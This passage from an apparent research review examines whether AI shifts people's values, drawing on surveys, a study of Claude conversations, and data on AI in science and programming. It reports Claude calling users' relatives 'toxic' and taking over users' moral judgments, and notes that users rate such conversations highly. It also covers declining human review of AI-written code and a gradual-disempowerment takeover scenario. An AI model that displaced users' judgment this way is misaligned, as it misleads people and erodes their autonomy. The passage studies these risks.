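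Ageing may matter more for other values. *How Can the Global Ageing Affect the Global Value System?* also uses the World Values Survey and finds that older people give more weight to conserving tradition and order, after allowing for when they were born.

Cohort replacement alone could look like drift caused by AI. Suppose 1.5% of adults die each year and the same number of people turn 18. If the new adults are 40 percentage points more likely than those who died to want a chatbot's advice on personal problems, the share of adults who want it rises by 0.6 points a year (0.015 × 40). After three years the rise is 1.8 points, although no adult has changed their mind.

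A panel that follows the same people rules this out. But its members age during the study, so researchers still have to separate the effects of ageing from those of events, partly by comparing age groups. If 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds both move toward chatbots soon after a much better one appears, ageing is an unlikely cause. Researchers also need to apply the comparison test to people of the same age who use AI to different degrees.

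### What people say they want from AI

In Pew Research Center's repeated surveys of US adults, 44% used ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 34% a year earlier (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the 2026 survey, 20% had used a chatbot for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026).

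These figures describe what people do, which may differ from what they want. People have become more negative about AI as its use has grown. The survey company SSRS reports Pew's finding that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. This counts against the idea that people come to like whatever they use. But someone can worry about AI's effect on society and still start expecting her friends to reply immediately.

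Small differences in question wording can affect survey results more than several years of real change. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had social interactions with AI, while Pew's figure for companionship was 4%. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the center explains that it included people who used AI to amuse themselves or to get advice on personal matters. Pew also changed its questions about chatbot use in 2026, so its trend is only approximate.

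The largest baseline for what people want comes from Anthropic (2026), which surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and plans to repeat the survey regularly. Asked to pick three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% chose curing diseases, while therapy and reducing loneliness came last. People were also more willing to have AI involved in the parts of their job they thought it did well. Reverse adaptation would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible preference for using AI where it works. Even for the tasks they thought AI did best, nearly half wanted no AI in their own work.

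People who already use AI have different hopes from the general public. In interviews for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, about 14% of Claude users mainly wanted help with personal growth or wellbeing, which included companionship, and 8% mainly wanted to learn. These users volunteered and took part only once, so the difference doesn't show that using Claude changed them. One South Korean user talked to Claude while a friendship was strained, then lost the friend. "I should have talked with that friend, not you," the user told the AI interviewer. The definition of drift requires this kind of regret, but this is a single case.

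Surveys that follow the same people over time are smaller. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for more than a year. They rated themselves as increasingly dependent on AI, while their motivation to use it declined and both their positive and negative attitudes toward it weakened. This resembles the gap between wanting and liking in the satisfaction test, although feeling dependent is not the same as wanting.

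*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more for company, but using chatbots did not clearly make them feel less connected. On a single question about emotional isolation, greater use did predict greater isolation. Some people may therefore turn to chatbots because they lack company, while still wanting human company as much as before.

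For work and learning, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports three rounds of a survey about using AI to solve problems. The share of participants who said that using AI professionally was not cheating rose from 57% to about 70%, then levelled off. This change in a moral standard favours what AI makes easy, but it could also be a reasonable response to learning what AI is good for. Participants' trust in AI's safety also fell over the same period.

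The table compares the designs, including that of a six-round American panel on trust in AI and willingness to delegate tasks to it. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes the panel.

| Survey | Same people each time? | Number of people | Began before ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gottfried and colleagues (Pew)** | Uses a standing panel but reports separate snapshots | 5,119 in February 2026 | Only for some questions, such as concern about AI |
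| **Anthropic** | Has announced no plan to do so | 51,993 | No |
| ***Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*** | Yes | 114 | No |
| ***How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*** | Yes | 2,149, of whom 979 answered all four surveys | No |
| **Henestrosa** | Yes | 1,007, falling to 514 | No |
| ***Living with AI Companions*** | Yes | 1,182, falling to 439 | No, and all were already users |

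They all rely on people's own reports of how much they use AI, and none combines a baseline from before ChatGPT with repeated questions to the same people about what they want from friends, teachers or carers.

Dropout can also create the appearance of change. In Henestrosa's panel, the share of participants who used AI rose from 76% to 89%. Some may have started using it, but the same figures would result if nobody had started and 60% of the users but only 23% of the non-users had stayed. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes a clear example in a small panel on AI in museums. Both of its collection researchers left, including one who had strongly resisted AI, so the remaining group looked more accepting. Yearly interviews may also have led those who stayed to think about AI more, or to tell a tidy story of personal growth.

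### The panel that would be needed

Researchers can no longer recruit a panel of adults who have never lived alongside chatbots. About half of American adults don't use them, but most of these non-users say they are unlikely to start within a year, so they are a poor guide to how future users will change. A better option is to add questions about AI to household panels that were already asking about values before 2022. In *The German Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)*, Gnambs, Griese and Zinn (2026) note that such panels have rarely covered AI and offer a short questionnaire on its use in work, healthcare and education.

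The panel should also record how much people use AI. GESIS's *Digital technologies and sampling* describes a German panel that combines survey answers with records of web browsing. Some questions shouldn't mention AI. Researchers could ask whom people would turn to with a personal problem, how soon a friend should reply, and whether a good friend tells them when they are wrong. They should also ask for reasons and repeat some questions two weeks later to measure how much answers ordinarily vary. Adding a few new people each year would show whether repeated questioning had affected the others.

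A rough calculation shows how large the panel must be to detect a two-point shift, such as a fall from 50% to 48% in the share who would turn to a friend first. If s is the share of people who give different answers on two occasions, the number needed is

n = 7.84 × s / 0.02²

The 7.84 comes from the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. If people are as inconsistent as they were about kidneys, s is between 0.11 and 0.32, and the panel needs about 2,200 to 6,300 people. A survey that questions new people each time needs about 9,800 in each round, because the samples also differ by chance. Anthropic's survey is easily large enough to detect a two-point shift, but it couldn't show whether individuals had changed or younger people had replaced older ones.

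Comparing heavy and light users requires twice as many people in each group, or about 4,400 to 12,500. Only 46% of the people in the 12-month loneliness study answered all four surveys. At a similar completion rate, researchers would have to start with about 9,700 to 27,500 people in each group.

Even in a panel this large, people would choose how much they use AI, and those who choose to use it heavily may already have been changing. Researchers could offer a free subscription to a random half of the panel, making it a much longer version of the month-long trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). But many people would ignore the offer, and others would use AI heavily without it. If the offer raised the share of heavy users by 20 points, heavy use would have to change people's answers by 10 points to produce a two-point difference between the halves.

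## Records of how people and organizations use AI

Companies already hold records of what millions of people do with AI, more people than any research panel could include. The records also don't depend on anyone's memory. But as in a panel, people choose how much they use AI.

### Asking a chatbot who is right

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead someone to believe something false, to make a value judgment that wasn't really their own, or to act against their values.

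The part about value judgments is the most relevant to drift. A conversation has "value judgment distortion potential" if the user leaves it to the AI to make moral judgments or work out what the user values. The researchers rated this potential on four levels.

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| **None** | The AI helps the user work out their own values |
| **Mild** | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but keeps the final say |
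| **Moderate** | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong, including whether they are a good person |
| **Severe** | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI and may say they trust only its guidance |

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one.

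Each of the three kinds of distortion potential reached the severe level in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. For value judgments, Sharma and colleagues examined 7,883 conversations at the moderate or severe level, about one in 190 of the sample. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached at least the moderate level for one or more of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The 8% covers all three kinds, so the rate for value judgments alone is probably lower.

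Typically, a user described a conflict with a partner or relative and asked "am I wrong?" Claude then called the other person "toxic" or "narcissistic", or told the user what to do. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

A person can ask for a verdict without adopting someone else's standards. The woman who stopped ringing her friend might ask a chatbot who was right in a quarrel and treat its answer as one opinion among several. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. Her goals would shift only if she came to judge her relationships by whatever standard the chatbot applied most readily, for example that anyone who upsets her is toxic.

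The researchers also searched for signs that the distortion had actually happened. They found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values. They found no case of a distorted value judgment.

This null result is weak evidence that such cases don't occur. The method could detect a case only if the user recognized it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who realizes months later that a chatbot talked them out of a friendship is unlikely to return to the old conversation to say so, and someone whose standards have fully shifted would see no problem to mention. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the same method did flag some distorted value judgments, and users rated those conversations lower than average.

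### High ratings and a rising trend

That separate set contained more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, each with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. For all three kinds of distortion potential, conversations at the moderate or severe level got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trained on these ratings alone would therefore have the incentive, described in formal models, to influence people.

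Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, so the topic of conversation doesn't explain the higher ratings. But users choose when to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief also gave above-average ratings, which suggests they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

Anthropic's training did not simply reproduce this preference. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard reward model to select among them. The selected answers took over the user's judgment about as often as answers picked at random, so the reward model hardly encouraged this behaviour, but it didn't discourage it either.

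Moderate and severe cases became more common during the year, most sharply around June 2025, though they stayed below 10% of rated conversations. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before. The direction test predicts that people's wants will move when AI's abilities do, so the timing is suggestive. But the increase took several months, whereas a new model becomes available all at once. Users also talked about personal subjects more often, which can't fully explain the increase because the rate rose within those subjects too.

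The researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause, and a change in who leaves ratings could have produced some of it. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in January. They rate 500 to complain that Claude got something wrong, and 50 of the other 500 involve handing over a moral judgment. By December Claude makes fewer mistakes, so complaints fall to 200 and nothing else changes. Conversations that hand over a moral judgment are now 50 of 700, or 7.1%, up from 5% in January, although users are no more willing to hand one over.

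These data don't allow the comparison test, because they include neither people without AI nor the same person at different times. Anthropic could partly fix this by following some users for a year, with their permission, and counting how often each one asks for a verdict.

### Scientists who study what AI can study

A scientist's choice of topic can commit years of work, so it is better evidence of what someone wants than a single conversation. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, dating from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and experts who checked a sample mostly agreed with it.

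Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

Hao and colleagues used another model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the range of topics by drawing batches of papers and calculating how widely each batch spread. Batches of AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on the same problem without building on each other's results.

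The study describes this as a contraction of science's focus, but its 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed all of science by that much. Papers that share a method also share some vocabulary, which may make their subjects look closer than they are. Comparing AI papers with papers that share another technique, such as electron microscopy, would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of sharing any method.

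Even if scientists who use AI do choose from a narrower range of topics, their goals may not have changed. A marine biologist might be equally curious about how whale songs change and how a rare deep-sea squid mates. Researchers have thousands of hours of whale recordings but only a few sightings of the squid. Each project would once have taken two years, but AI cuts the whale project to six months, so she chooses the whales, though she is as curious about the squid as ever. If she later comes to think that a question without a large dataset isn't worth asking, her goals have shifted too, but her list of publications would look the same either way.

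Hao and colleagues found almost no relationship between scientists' use of AI on a topic and how popular, influential or well funded that topic already was. Scientists used AI where there was plenty of data, which it needs. This makes fashion and funding less likely explanations, though scientists may still have used AI on these topics because abundant data made it easier to use.

Selection could explain much of the difference in output, because a scientist with a large laboratory and good students would probably publish more even without AI, and might also adopt it sooner. The difference remained when the researchers compared scientists whose early careers were similar, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the period they studied was before chatbots, and they call their results for the latest models preliminary.

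Competition is another explanation. If AI users get ahead sooner, a young scientist who dislikes the narrower topics may feel she has to work on them. Aiken (2026) blames incentives that reward speed and volume. In a 2025 survey that Aiken cites, 58% of researchers worldwide used AI, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of those in the United States thought it would improve the quality of their work. If they had come to value whatever AI does well, more would presumably have expected an improvement, so these figures fit better with researchers adopting AI to keep up.

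### More ideas than anyone can test

Surveys of scientists give some indication of their motives. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), who mostly work at Google and Google DeepMind, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. For 44%, the main obstacle in their work had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data.

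Scientists who count untested hypotheses as a backlog still think somebody ought to test them. If the number of hypotheses had become their goal, they would have no reason to regard the untested ones as unfinished work. A growing backlog therefore doesn't by itself show reverse adaptation, even though AI makes hypotheses easier to produce. Most of those who saved time with AI also spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, so they had not simply lowered their standards to match what it produced.

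Nearly half the scientists said that AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, although most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu suggests that AI could widen people's ambitions by helping them combine ideas from different disciplines. But in Codreanu's view, they may still prefer projects that AI can help them finish.

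If scientists prefer such projects, they may, like the marine biologist, be choosing them because they cost less. They may also misjudge their reasons for choosing a project, as people often do. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. The survey had no comparison group of scientists who worked without AI. Tight budgets could also have made the participants' projects safer.

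AI is probably most likely to influence what scientists want to know when they have not yet settled on a question. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to suggest what to investigate when they were looking for a direction, but when they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Researchers could compare ChatGPT's suggestions with the projects these scientists went on to start. If the scientists mostly ignored the suggestions, there would be little reason to worry that AI shifts their goals in this way.

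### More code than finished software

Researchers can count output at each stage of programming separately, so they can see where the gains from AI stop. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

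| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| **Lines of code** | 17.3 times |
| **Files changed** | 3.9 times |
| **Commits (saved sets of changes)** | 2.8 times |
| **Pull requests (changes proposed for review)** | 2.5 times |
| **Projects worked on** | 1.5 times |
| **Releases (finished versions)** | 1.3 times |

A company that measured its progress in lines of code would think AI had transformed it, even if its releases had increased only moderately. The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four.

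Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release, and AI has not sped up those people as much. The researchers estimate how easily AI's output can replace the human effort that follows it, using a number called the elasticity of substitution. A value of 0 would mean that it can't replace human effort at all, and their estimate is 0.25. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, output is

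Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of work that reaches the human stage, H is the human effort available there, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If A rises to 2.8, as commits did, and H stays at 1, output rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output only to 1.26.

This account doesn't require anyone's goals to have changed. Developers may want to release good software as much as ever but have more code waiting for review. The new apps that few people use may also exist because apps now take less time to build. If an app once took three months and now takes a weekend, people will build apps they previously thought weren't worth the effort. Some of these may suit their makers well without attracting many downloads.

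### When a measure becomes the goal

A measure is more likely to replace a goal when someone in charge turns it into a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The officer chose to measure productivity by how many pull requests, or proposed code changes, each engineer had merged into the company's code. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

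Engineers can raise such a number without doing more work, for example by splitting one change into two. The researchers found little sign of this. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell. New features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Longer working weeks accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose as each developer started using AI and kept using it. It did not jump when the target was announced, as it probably would have if engineers had started gaming the measure.

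Colleagues became less likely to review a code change before the company accepted it. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's measure left out something that people had valued, as the College Board's exams did when they left out writing.

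The engineers' idea of an adequate review may have shifted toward what AI could supply. But each reviewer also had about twice as many pull requests to handle, so they may have wanted to review as carefully as before and lacked the time. He et al. found some support for this second explanation. When they compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments, and reviewers took about 20% longer over them. So reviewers still seemed to care about the code they had time to read.

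The thinner reviews had not caused obvious damage, since the share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. That share would not reflect code that works today but is hard to maintain. The researchers also stress that they did not measure the value of the extra code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) allows a rough comparison, using public code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run AI projects. By June 2026, comments on pull requests with traceable AI use had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate, and comments on those without it had fallen to 46%. If reviewers had changed their behaviour only toward AI-written code, the second figure should have stayed near 100%.

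The decline in both groups has at least three possible explanations. Reviewers who are busy with AI-written code have less time for everything else. Some of the apparently human code may come from AI that left no trace. Or reviewers may have come to expect less discussion of any change, whoever wrote it. The third explanation is the closest to reverse adaptation. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because the same people often review both kinds of code, but the restoration test might. If a company gave its reviewers enough time for a month and they still approved most changes without comment, lack of time would no longer be a good explanation.

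The company's managers are more likely than its engineers to have let the measure replace the goal. A researcher could test this by asking a manager to choose between two imaginary quarters. In the first, the team merges 400 pull requests and releases 10 useful improvements. In the second, it merges 250 and releases 15. A manager who prefers the first may have adopted the measure as a goal, but may also have a bonus that depends on it. The researcher would therefore have to ask again, telling the manager to assume that nobody rewards or publishes the count. If the manager still chose the first quarter, that would be good evidence of value capture. None of these studies asked such a question, so they show measures diverging from what people presumably care about, but they don't show that people have started to care about the measures instead.

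### Whether institutions could stop serving human values

Organizations might also neglect what people want even if nobody's values change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could come to do this. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run them. A government that depends on workers' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep those workers reasonably healthy and content. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less, and people lose some of their influence over them. Competition makes this hard to stop, because an organization that keeps people in slower or more expensive roles may lose to one that doesn't.

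On this view, people could lose control without a sudden breakthrough in AI or an AI system seizing power. The researchers think this could eventually lead to an existential catastrophe, by which they mean a permanent loss of humanity's influence over its future.

This is almost the reverse of Winner's idea, because people may still want the same things while the system stops supplying them. The two processes could reinforce each other, since people who have come to want what the system provides have less reason to object to it. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest the processes could also be connected through teams of people and AI, which people will probably compete with before they compete with AI that works alone. If those teams are more efficient but their members leave value judgments to the AI, important work could stop reflecting human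 values even though people still appear to be doing it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a serious gap, because AI development needs investors, electricity and some public consent, and mass unemployment or political unrest could threaten all three. The scenarios could still hold after a slowdown, though, if existing AI is already enough to displace many people. Rival companies and countries might also keep investing through the unrest for fear of falling behind.

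Records of programming provide evidence about the early steps of the argument. Demirer and colleagues found that finished software still depends heavily on human effort, which gives the people who supply it some bargaining power. But a company also has a reason to remove people who cause a bottleneck. The company that He and colleagues studied automated much of its reviewing within months. This is a small example of an institution needing people less for one task, but not of it escaping human control, since managers made the decision and could presumably reverse it.

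Human oversight can seem to be declining faster than it is if the heaviest AI users already had less of it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the share of pull requests with a human review fell below 30% for contributors who appeared to be running fleets of AI agents, compared with about 80% for pull requests without AI. But only about half of those contributors' pull requests had a human review in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so AI can't account for the whole gap.

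Science may be a closer example of reverse adaptation. If career rewards are drawing researchers toward topics with plenty of data, the range of topics could narrow without anyone wanting it to. But scientists still choose the topics and judge the results, and Hao and colleagues didn't ask them what range of topics they thought science should cover.

### Refusing to adapt

Institutions do not always have to adapt to AI. *Education Week* reported in September 2026 that the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, had announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Both districts acted when chatbots were cheap, popular and easy to use for schoolwork. Refusal may be easier for school districts than for software companies because they face less direct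 competition.

People can also accept AI for some purposes and refuse it for others. For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), the research institute Ai2 asked 17 scientists what they want to check, protect and keep under human control when they delegate research to AI. Their answers are evidence that people can use these tools and keep their own standards. But the sample is small, and people don't always live up to the standards they describe. The reviewers at the software company, for example, may have believed in careful review while they approved changes without comment.

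The bans show that officials can resist adaptation, but not whether students' own wishes have changed. A 13-year-old who can't use a chatbot at school may still want to, and may use one at home. New York's ban covers students only through middle school, so researchers could ask middle school and high school students there each year whether they would rather work through a problem with a teacher or get an answer at once. Older students may differ from younger ones anyway, so the researchers would also need to survey the same age groups in a district without a ban. If the gap between the age groups grew faster in New York than in the other district, access to AI at school would be a likely reason.
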